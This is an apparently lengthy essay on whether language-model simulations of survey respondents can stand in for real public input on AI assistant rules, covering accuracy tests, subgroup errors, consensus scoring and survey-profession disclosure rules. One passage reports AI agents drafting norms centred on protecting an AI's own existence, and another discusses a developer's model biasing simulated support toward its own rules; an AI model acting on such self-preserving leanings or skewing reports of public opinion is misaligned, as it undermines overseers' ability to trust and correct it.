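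Detailed information about each person doesn't guarantee a large improvement either. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* draws on data from over 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. In an earlier test, their digital twins (simulations by a model given each person's data) were right 72% of the time, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Across 19 new preregistered studies, the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal data.

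### Simulations and volunteers on the same questions

Without simulated respondents, most collective-alignment projects would use volunteers, who have biases of their own. The most useful experiment would put the same questions, in the same month, to a simulation, a weighted volunteer sample and a good random sample, with the random sample as the benchmark. Such comparisons are very rare. Most tests compare the simulation with a single human sample and count every difference as the simulation's error.

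It is tempting to fill the gap with figures from separate studies. Verasight's June simulation had an average error of 6.6 points, and Pew's volunteer samples had one of 5.8, so the two methods seem nearly equal. But Pew compared its volunteers with government records, mostly on facts about people's lives. Verasight compared its simulation with the pooled answers of its own panel members, mostly on political opinions. If that panel is typically 5 points from the truth, and its errors are unrelated to the simulation's, then the simulation's typical distance from the truth is about:

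√(6.6² + 5²) ≈ 8.3 points

Verasight's benchmark may also make the simulation look better than it is. The personas' politics came from the same interviews as the benchmark, so the simulation started with nearly the right mix of attitudes. A developer simulating its chatbot's users would not have this advantage.

The Prolific study included a second human sample, which came closer to the original results than any simulation did. This is good evidence that the survey was consistent. It is weaker evidence that the results were accurate if both samples came from Prolific, as seems likely, because they would have the same biases.

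In the running example, 40% of adults would say yes to the question about political opinions, but 46% of volunteers do. If a volunteer sample is the benchmark, a second volunteer sample will also give about 46% and appear perfect, while a simulation that gives 42% will appear to be 4 points off. Compared with the true figure for all adults, the simulation is off by 2 points and the volunteers by 6, so the test would rank the two methods in the wrong order.

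The direct comparison most favourable to simulation comes from a team led by Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics and Ben Warner. Warner also works for Electric Twin, the company whose simulated respondents the study tested. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports that the team gave the same questionnaire, with the same recruitment quotas, to people from several online platforms. Estimates of how people would vote differed by 10 to 20 points between platforms, so at least one platform must have been wrong by 5 to 10 points or more, an error as large as those of many simulations in this section.

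Muthukrishna told CMOtech Asia that on most questions the simulated respondents "landed within the same range as the responses of real people". That standard is easy to meet when the range is so wide. If the platforms' estimates run from 35% to 50%, any simulated figure in between passes, regardless of the true figure. Adding another platform can widen this range but never narrow it, so poor data from one platform can make the test easier to pass.

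The Senate forecast is the best available comparison in one important respect, because the election result shows which method was closer. The polling averages were closer, by about 1 percentage point in each party's share. But they combined many professional polls, some of which used random samples, so a developer that recruits a thousand volunteers once can't count on doing as well.

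## Whether accuracy on opinion polls carries over to questions about AI behaviour

Most tests of simulated respondents use familiar political questions, and Morris and colleagues found that models do much worse on novel ones. A developer's questions about its chatbot are mostly novel, so the error on them may be larger than the 4 or 7 points seen on political polls.

### Which opinions a model can predict

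Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, compared topics within a single telephone survey of 1,206 people, conducted after Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. Language models received each person's demographic traits and answers to 28 questions, along with figures on how the whole population had answered, and then predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions.

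The study's main measure is exact match, the share of people whose exact answer a model picked. For comparison, the researchers trained a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, on about 960 real people's answers to the same questions. The random forest scored 58.3% overall, the best of three language models scored 52.1%, and giving everyone the most common answer scored 46.6%. The table shows scores for some of the topics, with the language models' scores averaged.

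| Topic | Answer options | Language models | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 5 | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| The government's handling of COVID-19 | 4 | 62.7% | 65.8% |
| Trust in institutions | 4 | 60.4% | 64.4% |
| The economy next year | 5 | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| Liking for the governing party | 11 | 29.5% | 40.8% |
| Independence or unification with China | 11 | 23.3% | 56.1% |

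Ku and colleagues attribute the ranking to party loyalty, which largely determines people's views on the first three topics but not their economic outlook. However, the lowest scores all come from questions with 11 options, where an exact match is harder. Liking for the governing party is a highly partisan question, yet the models scored only 29.5% on it. Among questions with five or fewer options, the scores ranged only from 44% to 67%.

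The random forest is a fairer comparison because it predicted answers on the same scales. The language models matched it on which party would best improve welfare but trailed it by 33 points on independence. The random forest had learned from real answers how people's positions on independence relate to their other views, while the language models had to predict this relationship without those answers. Language models could have the same difficulty with a developer's questions about its chatbot.

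These percentages can't be converted into an error in the national share. The models already had population figures, which a developer asking a new question does not have, and accuracy about individuals only loosely limits the error in a total.

### Where questions about AI behaviour would fall

If party loyalty makes opinions predictable, opinions about chatbots should be among the harder ones to predict, because political parties have no long-standing position on whether an assistant should give its own views. Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, surveyed 420 software developers in Silicon Valley about ethics at work and found that liberals and conservatives had similar concerns about technology's effects on society. The researchers then had five companies' models simulate the survey, which included many questions that they believed nobody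 had asked before. The simulated results looked plausible but missed the counterintuitive findings. One surprise in the human data was that people with no strong political alignment cared least about ethical issues.

The public's views on AI can be surprising too. In the Global Dialogues data that Agnew describes, 56.6% of people trusted AI chatbots but only 34.6% trusted AI companies. If a model's estimate of trust in chatbots matched the figure for companies, it would be 22 points too low.

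Other evidence is less discouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found that digital twins did worse on political questions than on social and personality ones, so political topics aren't always the easiest to predict. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes earlier work in which training a model on international survey results improved its predictions, even for questions and countries absent from the training data.

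Answers to some questions about AI are also easy to predict because nearly everyone agrees. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a Swiss language model, includes a survey on how far chatbots should follow the principles of a Swiss AI charter. Approval was about 95% for collective decision-making and 97% for human agency. A model that predicted unanimous approval would be only 3 to 5 points off. But a developer already knows that people like such principles, and needs to know which they would choose when two conflict.

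### Direct tests on chatbot responses

No published study appears to have asked simulated respondents and a random sample of people the same questions about how an AI should behave. The closest test is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used 530 volunteers from 52 countries, first recruited through Prolific. They talked with four versions of a chatbot and ranked them, and did this four times, including once on a controversial subject and once on their emotional wellbeing.

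GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographic traits and their own descriptions of their values and of how AI should behave. In one condition it ranked the chatbots after reading the participant's conversations, and in the other it held its own conversations first. The researchers also checked how well participants' own rankings agreed with their scores for the same chatbots. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's rank correlations.

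| | Identified the person's favourite | Pairs in the same order as the person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 32% | about 56% |
| GPT-4o, person's conversations | 40% | about 61% |
| The person's own scores | 69% | about 79% |

GPT-4o was therefore a poor guide to individuals, but it did much better on the overall ranking. After its own conversations, its combined rankings put the four chatbots in the same order as people's did. After reading people's conversations, it swapped only the top two, which were nearly tied.

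This is the best evidence so far that simulation can recover a group's preferences about AI responses, but the test was easy. People tended to prefer longer replies. First replies averaged 262 characters for the least popular chatbot, 306 for the next and 355 for the top two, so sorting the chatbots by length alone would have given nearly the same ranking.

An automated grader scored how far each chatbot committed to clear positions. Other things being equal, people were slightly more likely to rank a more opinionated chatbot first, and the simulated users' preference didn't differ significantly from theirs. This bears on whether an assistant should give its own view, but the result covers all the conversations, few of which may have involved contested politics. When GPT-4o chose the topics, it tended to pick subjects such as remote work and avoided abortion, immigration and Israel–Palestine,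 which real people raised. A developer that relied on such conversations would seldom see the contested topics that a rule about giving opinions is meant to cover. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues note that more advanced simulators now exist.

Other studies use real judgements of chatbots but don't settle the question. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing simulations, includes 990 conversations that 173 people in the United States and India rated for safety. The best model tested scored 40.8 out of 100 overall, but that score doesn't show how well it predicted the safety ratings. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) uses the same kind of ratings to test models' estimates of group opinion. Under its sample prompt, a response is unsafe if it "expresses a political stance", so the model's answers couldn't show whether people object to chatbots having opinions.

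*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) combined simulated ratings of AI responses with ratings from an unrepresentative group of people. Neither source alone gave reliable confidence intervals, but a doubly robust combination of the two did. The researchers set the quality of the simulated ratings and the bias of the human sample themselves, so the experiment can't show which source is more accurate in practice.

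The Collective Intelligence Project has designed a test much closer to what a developer needs. Its *Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* gives a model a group's answers to some Global Dialogues questions, such as whether emotional bonds with pets or fictional characters are acceptable. The model then predicts how the group divides on a question it hasn't seen, such as whether bonds with AI chatbots are acceptable. The organisation published the method without any scores.

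Researchers could also build a test from existing human data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues describe as 233,000 comparisons of AI responses by representative samples in five countries. OpenAI's CoVal is another candidate. Hitzig and colleagues built its prompts around parts of the Model Spec that people could reasonably dispute, including the rule on objectivity. But their validation study tested criteria that people had written and didn't test simulated respondents.

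Even a model that predicted people's choices perfectly could mislead a developer about why people made them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The rater preferred the more detailed of two replies, so a model might infer that people want detail, but the rater's written explanation was that the other reply seemed dismissive. In the study's survey, people preferred a set of principles built from human reasons and values to one inferred from choices alone.

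### When the developer's own model plays the public

A developer that uses its own model to simulate public opinion on its rules has already trained that model to follow them. If this training affects the simulated answers, the errors may favour those rules.

Suppose a share P of the public approves of a rule, and a fraction k of simulated respondents approve of it whatever their persona. If the rest are accurate, the simulation reports:

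(1 − k)P + k

This is the same formula as for bogus respondents who say yes to everything. If 45% of people approve and k is 10%, the simulated approval is 50.5%, so a rule that most people oppose appears to have majority support. The error is k(1 − P), or 1 point for a rule with 90% approval and 9 points for one with 10%. The error is largest for unpopular rules, which the developer most needs to find, and averaging over many rules won't remove it.

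Some evidence suggests that a model's views affect its simulations. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which simulated partisans drifted during debates towards the underlying model's own position. Models from different companies also differ in their views about AI. When AI agents drafted norms for AI in *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), DeepSeek's model concentrated on protecting an AI's existence, while Z.ai's favoured freedom of thought and expression. The agents weren't imitating the public, so this shows only that models have leanings that could affect a simulation.

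Developers teach a model most of their rules during post-training, which turns a base model (one trained only to continue text) into an assistant. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on economic questions from Pew's panel. The base models were better at answering as individual respondents, while the post-trained ones were generally better at estimating a group's answers directly. SimBench found that this kind of training improves predictions where most people agree and worsens them where people are divided. Developers have the most reason to consult the public on divisive questions.

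The effect also depends on the model. Ku and colleagues edited their three models to remove the tendency to refuse requests. Exact match fell by 6.1 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 2.3 points for Google's Gemma 3, but hardly changed for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. On the independence question, gpt-oss got worse and Gemma 3 got better. Safety training evidently doesn't always make simulation less accurate. But the edit targeted refusals and probably left most of the models' other training intact, so it only partly tests the circularity argument.

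None of these studies measured whether a company's model exaggerates support for the company's own rules. Such exaggeration is plausible, but its size is unknown.

A developer could reduce the problem by using its own base model, even if it hasn't released it, but would lose some accuracy on direct estimates, the method that worked best in Prolific's study. It could instead use other companies' models, but this helps only if their errors are different. In Miklian and colleagues' study, models from five companies erred in similar ways, and the human data was the outlier. If the models disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The most dependable remedy is to collect answers from real people, which the developer can compare with the simulation to see how far it favours existing rules.

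Using a model as the judge can also reintroduce circularity after real people have given their views. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests models against 75 principles from the public constitution that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project produced. GPT-5.2 ranks the models' responses, so the results depend on how a company's model applies the public's principles.

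### Answer order, prompts and model versions

Simulated opinion can also depend on the order of the answers, which should be irrelevant. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models, without personas. The models favoured whichever answer was labelled "A". When the researchers averaged over every order of the answers, most models' responses were close to an even split, whatever the question.

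Those models are old, but some newer ones have the same problem. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o ranked the first chatbot in its prompt best 44.9% of the time after its own conversations, and the last one only 7.2% of the time. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%.

Randomising the order of the options helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose 20% of people would say yes to a question, and a model picks the first option 30% of the time regardless of content and is otherwise accurate. It answers yes 44% of the time if "yes" comes first and 14% if "no" does. Averaging the two gives 29%, which no longer depends on the order but is still 9 points too high.

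The accuracy of simulated answers can also depend on how the researcher sets up the simulation. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings, the personal details in the prompt and whether the questions were asked together or separately. Set-ups that did well on one measure, such as ranking people correctly, often did badly on another, such as reproducing the spread of answers. When Cummins reran one of Argyle and colleagues' studies with 66 set-ups, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

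An analyst who chooses among set-ups after seeing their results can get the answer they want, deliberately or not. If a developer tries 20 reasonable set-ups whose errors are unrelated, average zero and are typically 5 points in either direction, the most favourable result will on average be about 9 points too favourable. Choosing the set-up before seeing any results prevents this, although the chosen one may still be inaccurate.

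Changing the model can change the results too. A developer might adopt a rule, train its next model to follow it, and then repeat the simulated survey with that model. Simulated support for the rule could then rise even if no one had changed their mind.

Analysts also choose the panel, the wording and the weights in surveys of real people. The gap between the Prolific and Ipsos samples on banning sentient AI was as large as many simulation errors. But analysts can try another simulation prompt for almost nothing, compared with thousands of dollars for another panel.

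Volunteers' selection bias also varies by question, and on questions about AI it may favour the developer. By September 2025, only 2.1% of PRISM-X's participants had never used a language model, and 32.3% used one daily. People who are comfortable with chatbots may be more likely to approve of how chatbots behave now. A developer therefore can't assume that volunteers' or a model's errors on health or voting questions will carry over to its own questions.

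### A test a developer could run

A developer can measure both errors on a random subset of its own prompts. Suppose it has 1,000 prompts, each with a yes-or-no question about how the assistant should respond. It sets aside 60 at random and uses only the others to choose its model, personas and wording. It then fixes those choices, records the simulated answers to the 60 questions, and gets 200 answers to each question from a random sample of people. If everyone answers 20 questions, this takes 600 people and costs about $6,600 at Pew's average payment, plus recruitment. The developer also asks its usual volunteers the same 60 questions.

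The human shares contain chance error, which the developer has to subtract. If p is the share of people who say yes to a question and n is the number who answered, then averaging over the 60 questions gives:

model's mean squared error ≈ average of (simulated share − p)² − average of p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

With 200 answers to each question, the chance error is about 3.5 points if opinion is evenly split. If the typical gap between the simulated and human shares is 8.7 points, the model's typical error is √(8.7² − 3.5²), or about 8 points. The same calculation gives the volunteers' typical bias, except that it subtracts the chance error in both human samples.

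Suppose the volunteers' bias turns out to be 5 points. On an evenly split question, and ignoring any precision lost to weighting, the number of volunteers needed to match the model is:

0.25 / (0.08² − 0.05²) ≈ 64

For the other 940 prompts, the simulation would then be more accurate than 17 volunteers per prompt, whose typical total error would be about 13 points, but less accurate than 200, whose error would be about 6. If the measured errors were different, this ranking could change.

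The developer can use the same data to test for circularity. For each question, it notes which answer its current rules favour and subtracts the human support for that answer from the simulated support. It then averages these differences across the questions. With 60 questions and gaps of this size, the average would have a standard error of a little over 1 point, so the developer could probably detect a 3-point lean towards its current rules. It should run the same check on its volunteers.

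Drawing the prompts at random matters, because a hand-picked set might contain too many familiar questions. Even a random set of 60 can miss rare failures. If the model is badly wrong on 1% of prompts, the set has a 55% chance of including none of them. The human answers should also be new, since PRISM and CoVal are public and newer models may have trained on them.

The developer would need to repeat the test for each new model, but it might be able to reuse the same human answers for several generations of models if it keeps them out of its training data. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Nearly half made edits when given the chance, but the edits were mostly small.

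## Minorities, subgroups and disagreement

An estimate of national opinion can be accurate overall and badly wrong about a minority. This matters for collective alignment because developers sometimes choose rules based on acceptance across different groups as well as total support.

### Scoring agreement across groups

The Collective Constitutional AI project ranked the public's statements by a score called group-aware consensus. Huang and colleagues collected the votes with Polis, an online voting tool, and placed each participant on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and a clustering method divided the map into two opinion groups. A statement's score is the product of the groups' agreement rates:

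score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

With more groups, the formula has more terms. The score can never be higher than the agreement rate in the least favourable group, so a large group's support can't make up for a small group's rejection. Scores in the project ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, and the effective cut-off was 0.723. To pass, a statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in each group, and about 85% in each if both groups agreed at the same rate.

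Write m for the average of the two agreement rates and d for half the gap between them. Then:

score = (m + d)(m − d) = m² − d²

A simulation that gets the average right but makes the gap between two groups too small will overstate the score. In this hypothetical example, the groups are the same size and the simulation shrinks the gap to a fifth of its real size. Under the first principle, the assistant should give its own view on contested issues, and under the second, it should set out the arguments on each side.

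| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view, real public | 95% | 45% | 70% | 0.43 |
| Own view, simulated public | 75% | 65% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Both sides, real public | 68% | 68% | 68% | 0.46 |
| Both sides, simulated public | 68% | 68% | 68% | 0.46 |

The simulation gets both averages exactly right. But it selects the first principle, which most of group B doesn't support, while the real public's votes select the second.

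Scores based on real votes are noisy too. The project's 38,252 votes average at most about 140 for each of the 275 statements that passed moderation. If two groups cast 70 votes each and 85% of each group agreed, the score would have a margin of error of about 0.10 even with random samples. Chance probably decided which statements near the cut-off were included.

The score also protects only the groups found by the clustering, which sorts people by their opinions, not by age, race or religion. Suppose a minority makes up 2% of participants, and all its members fall into a cluster that contains half of all participants. If they all reject a statement that everyone else in the cluster accepts, the cluster's agreement is still 96%. A developer that wants to know what the minority's members think has to look at their answers separately.

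### Twenty people in a thousand

A random sample of 1,000 people will include about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the population. On an evenly split question, the 95% margin of error for those 20 is about 22 percentage points.

Weighting usually makes the margin of error larger. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of 7.1 points for 299 women aged 18 to 29. A simple random sample of 299 would have a margin of 5.7 points, so these women's answers are about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 190.

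A sample of 20 people can still reveal a large disagreement. If only 4 of them approve of a rule, the group's true approval is probably between 8% and 42%, which is below a national figure of 60%. But a sample that small can't distinguish 45% approval from 60%.

The usual remedy is oversampling, which means making a small group a larger share of the sample than it is of the population. Pew Research Center (2026) did this for Hispanic, Black and Asian adults when it recruited panel members in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The analyst then weights the group back to its true share, as in the earlier example of a 10% minority. If a developer draws 200 of its 1,000 respondents from the 2% group, the group's margin falls from 22 points to 7. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size for the national estimate falls to about 830, which raises its margin only from 3.1 points to 3.4.

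This is a very good trade if the developer can find the 200 people. The developer can select them directly from a panel that already records its members' traits, which avoids the 10,000 or so interviews that a survey recruited by address would need. Volunteers are easier to find, but in Pew's benchmark tests, the volunteer samples' average error for Hispanic adults was about 11 points. By the break-even rule, a sample with a bias that large is about as accurate as a random sample of 20 people, however many volunteers it includes.

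A second remedy is small-area estimation, which statisticians developed for places with few respondents. It combines a small group's own answers with a prediction from a statistical model fitted to everyone's answers. Multilevel regression, described earlier, is one way to do this. If the model's predictions for groups are typically 10 points from the truth, a prediction adds about as much information as 25 more respondents. For a group with 20 respondents, combining the two reduces the typical error from 11 points to about 7.5.

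Combining a group's survey responses with a model's prediction makes unusual groups look less unusual than they are. If 20% of a group's 20 respondents approve of a rule and the model predicts 60%, the combined estimate is 42%.

### Filling the gap with simulated people

A developer can simulate 10,000 members of a 2% group as easily as 20, so a group's small share of the population doesn't limit the number of simulated respondents. A simulation only needs a typical error below 11 points for the group to be more accurate than 20 random people. Several simulations have had smaller errors than that for whole populations.

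Rothschild and colleagues compare this use of language models to multilevel regression, since both estimate answers for groups with little data. But a regression's assumptions are explicit, whereas how a language model extrapolates is hard to inspect. The task force considers the risk greater where human data are sparse or missing, which is where a developer would most want to use a language model.

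In Verasight's first test, subgroup errors averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest groups, according to the company's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*. A random sample of 20 people misses by about 9 points on average, so the simulation was about as accurate as such a sample for a typical subgroup and far less accurate for some. Part of the 30-point error may be chance error in the human answers, because the smallest subgroups in Verasight's survey also had few members.

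In a broader test, *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics including politics, values and technology use. It found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

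In Imam's European study, Claude did predict group results more accurately than the national average did, but it started from the real national figure, which makes the task easier. A developer that has run a national survey could use such predictions in place of the regression in small-area estimation.

### Why some simulations exaggerate differences and others shrink them

Two large American tests from 2026 found opposite errors. In one, Pew's digital twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal (Smith and colleagues). The twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

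In its Senate forecast, Verasight compared the simulated voters with subgroup figures from the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation mostly got the direction of the divides between subgroups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made them too small. Its errors were largest for young voters, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024.

One plausible explanation is how the researchers collected the answers. Pew's twins filled in questionnaires, while Verasight's model gave a probability for each voter. Models often give every simulated person the most likely answer, as in the Prolific study. If 55% of one group and 45% of another would say yes, this turns a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. If the real figures are 80% and 60%, both groups come out at 100% and the difference disappears. Averaging probabilities avoids this, but a model may give everyone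 a probability near 50%, which makes the groups look too similar.

Either error would distort group-aware consensus. If 80% of one group and 60% of another agree with a principle, it should score 0.48, but the most-likely-answer method gives it 1. If the figures are 55% and 45%, it should score 0.25, but the method gives it 0.

The subject matter could also explain the disagreement between the two tests. Ratto found that models shrink group differences on some topics and exaggerate them on others, and that different models sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. Pew and Verasight used different questions, models and information about each person, and it isn't yet known which of these differences mattered. A researcher could find out fairly cheaply by running one model on one set of personas and collecting both kinds of answer. Until then, a developer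 can't correct a simulation by widening or narrowing all its group differences by a fixed amount.

### Answering from the label

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) is the most detailed study of the problem. The researchers gave eleven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) a real person's demographic record and eight of their survey answers, then had the models predict the person's other answers. The people came from two American surveys, one on economic inequality and one on national identity. The researchers examined about 2,500 real differences between groups, each at least 5 points and too large to be explained by chance.

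The typical simulated difference was about a fifth of the real one. A conventional statistical model, trained on other respondents' answers to the same questions, recovered 74% of the typical difference in one survey and 55% in the other. The information needed to recover more of the difference was evidently available, but a developer with a new question has no such answers to train on.

The models did much better on people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, than on their attitudes. In the inequality survey, the middling model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes, compared with 92% and 77% for the statistical model. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White ones to say that reducing inequality shouldn't be a government priority, yet seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. The models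 also reversed some differences. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven models had atheists more likely to say it. Questions about how an AI should behave are about attitudes, so the attitude results are more relevant here.

These models were weak simulators overall, and their estimates for the whole sample were off by 22 to 51 points. A better simulation might flatten differences less, and larger models did reproduce more of them. The best of the models tested, which included newer commercial ones, reproduced about 60% of the differences in the inequality survey, while the statistical model reproduced 82%.

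Wang and colleagues also tested where the simulated differences came from by pairing each person's earlier answers with the demographic record of another person chosen at random. In reality, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. In the model's predictions, the gap was 51 points when the researchers grouped people by the income shown in the prompt, but only 2 points when they grouped them by their actual income. The predictions mostly followed the income in the prompt, even though the model also had eight of the person's own answers.

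A simulation can reproduce well-known group differences and still predict answers to a new question poorly. Developers often check simulated respondents by testing whether, for example, richer personas own more shares. A model can pass that check using only what its training data says about rich people. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model can predict what a religious minority thinks of a chatbot's rules, because few people have written about that.

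Models can also produce false differences between demographic groups. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports experiments that changed one demographic detail in the prompt at a time. The models' answers changed with every detail, including in ways the human data didn't support. The paper warns that a company using simulated people to check a product for unfair treatment could wrongly conclude that the product is unbiased.

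### Groups that look too uniform

Researchers use the word "flattening" for two different errors. Wang, Shan and Ku use it to mean that the differences between groups are too small. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who warned in an earlier paper that language models can misportray and flatten identity groups, use it to mean making the members of a group look more alike than they are. A simulation in which Catholics and atheists agree has the first error, and one in which all Catholics agree with one another has the second.

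The second error would hide dissent within a group. If 70% of a minority supports a rule and every simulated member supports it, the developer never learns that the other 30% object, or why, even though they might be the people the rule would harm.

Other statistical models, like language models, can produce answers that vary less than real ones. In Ku and colleagues' Taiwanese survey, the standard deviation of the three language models' predicted answers was 0.67 to 0.85 times that of the real answers. The figure was 0.72 for the random forest trained on real answers and 0.38 for a simpler statistical model that used only demographic traits.

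Simulated answers vary less than real ones partly because they are predictions. If the correlation between the best possible predictions and the real answers is ρ, the predictions' standard deviation is ρ times the real one. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the spread. A researcher can restore the spread by drawing each simulated answer at random from the predicted probabilities, but this doesn't identify which people hold the unusual views. On the question about Taiwan's relationship with China, two of the three language models produced more variation than real people did, and the models picked a person's actual answer less often than on any other question.

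So reduced variation doesn't prove that language models are unsuitable, since a trained random forest has the same fault. For yes-or-no questions, the overall variance is also almost useless for checking whether a simulation preserves differences between groups, because it depends only on the total share saying yes. If 80% of one group and 60% of an equally large one say yes, the variance across everyone is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A simulation that gives 70% for both groups has the same variance but loses the difference between them, so a developer has to compare the groups' results directly.

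### The people who cost most to reach

Simulation would save the most money on groups that are expensive to survey, but Rothschild and colleagues think it is probably also least accurate for those groups. This is their expectation, not a measured result. They also mention that models do especially badly on marginalised groups and culturally specific ideas.

Ratto's findings, Pew's errors for Black adults and the very large errors for Verasight's smallest subgroups all support the expectation. Pew's errors for Republicans fit it less well, because Republicans are a large group with well-documented opinions. A developer shouldn't assume that simulation is safe for a group just because the group is large.

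Correcting simulated answers with real ones still requires many real respondents from each group, because each group needs its own correction and model predictions add little precision. A correction based on 20 members of a group has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, the same as the 20 answers alone.

Rothschild and colleagues suggest a more modest use, running a simulation first to see which groups need a larger human sample. This could help when the simulation shows a group disagreeing with everyone else. But for three in ten of the real differences that Wang and colleagues studied, a researcher relying on the middling model's answers would have concluded that the groups were within 5 points of each other. A developer that oversampled only the groups such a simulation flagged would miss many of the minorities that disagree.

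## Whether a prediction of public opinion can count as public input

If simulated answers were as accurate as a good random survey, a developer could learn in an afternoon that 40% of a country's adults want its assistant to give its own view on contested political issues. But because the developer would not have asked anyone, it could not so easily claim that the public had a say in how the assistant handles those issues.

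### Measuring and forecasting

A poll can be a measurement or a forecast, and Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, argues that these are very different tasks. A measurement describes something that exists now, such as the share of adults who hold an opinion. A forecast predicts a future outcome, such as a count of ballots. Some experts forecast elections without talking to voters, relying instead on economic growth and the president's approval rating. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction and thinks the academic disputes are all about measurement. That is too generous to the models, which have often missed the results of new survey questions by more than 5 points. The distinction is still useful because it shows that simulated opinion about a chatbot rule is a forecast of a survey that nobody has run.

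Ordinary polls also rely on models, and Recht suspects that pollsters could forecast elections well without interviews. But a weighted poll still depends on its respondents' answers. If the whole country changed its mind tomorrow, a new poll would show it, while a simulation would give the same figure until the model received information about the change.

Recht is also unsure what surveys measure. A yes or no doesn't show what the respondent meant by it, and many people have probably never considered whether a chatbot should have political opinions. They may form a view only when someone asks, in which case a simulation predicts an opinion they don't hold yet.

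### The survey profession's rules

The task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research addressed this problem before accuracy. Rothschild and colleagues describe simulated answers as "at best" proxies for what people might say, and report no consensus on when, if ever, these can replace human answers. They prefer the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples" because the method doesn't sample anyone.

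Their May 2026 report sets out disclosures that the association's code requires. The table applies them to a hypothetical developer that has simulated the public's answers to one question.

| Required disclosure | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| The AI's role | Respondent |
| What it did, in plain language | A language model predicted how people with given traits would answer |
| Human oversight or validation, and how it worked | Researchers compared the model's predictions with real answers to 60 other questions |
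| Number of human respondents | None |

The developer must also label the answers as AI-generated. It may not call the simulated people "participants" or the exercise a "poll" or "survey", since those words imply that the data came mainly from humans. The task force advises against reporting the number of AI instances, which is a poor guide to bias, although its own example statement mentions 500 synthetic responses.

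That statement also includes the sentence "A margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses." This is right about the usual sampling margin but too strong if it covers every kind of interval, because Huang and colleagues' method produces an interval by testing a model against real answers to past questions.

Mixed designs are harder to classify. A random sample of 500 people with a small correction from a model is clearly still a survey, but an estimate that combines 17 people's answers with a model's predictions and gives the predictions 70% of the weight probably isn't. The task force expects digital twins to make the distinction even harder to draw and says the rules will need revisiting.

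The task force urges journals to require a second list, which covers the model's version, the dates of use, the prompts and settings, any fine-tuning, known biases and the reason for choosing that model. These details would help another researcher repeat the simulation. But no item covers the other set-ups the researcher tried and dropped, so a developer could complete the whole checklist and still report only the most favourable of 20 attempts.

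### What people can do that a prediction can't

Even if a model could forecast every election perfectly, few people would want to cancel the vote, because voting lets people remove a government and gives the losing side a reason to accept the result. A survey about chatbots does much less. Nobody elected the thousand or so volunteers who ranked responses for OpenAI, and they had no power to bind the company. Each supposed advantage of asking real people, rather than predicting their answers, should therefore be checked against what volunteers can do.

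One advantage of asking real people is that they can refuse to answer. Someone might refuse because the running question doesn't specify whether the user has asked for the assistant's opinion. A good enough model could predict that objection, but it couldn't refuse on anyone's behalf. If enough real people refuse, the developer has no survey, whereas the developer can always finish a simulation. Paid volunteers can refuse too, though they may lose their payment. People selected at random often refuse, which is one reason their response rates are so low.

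People can also change their minds after discussion, but a questionnaire gives them little chance to. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would allow more time for deliberation. This is a stronger reason to prefer citizens' assemblies to surveys than to prefer surveys to simulations.

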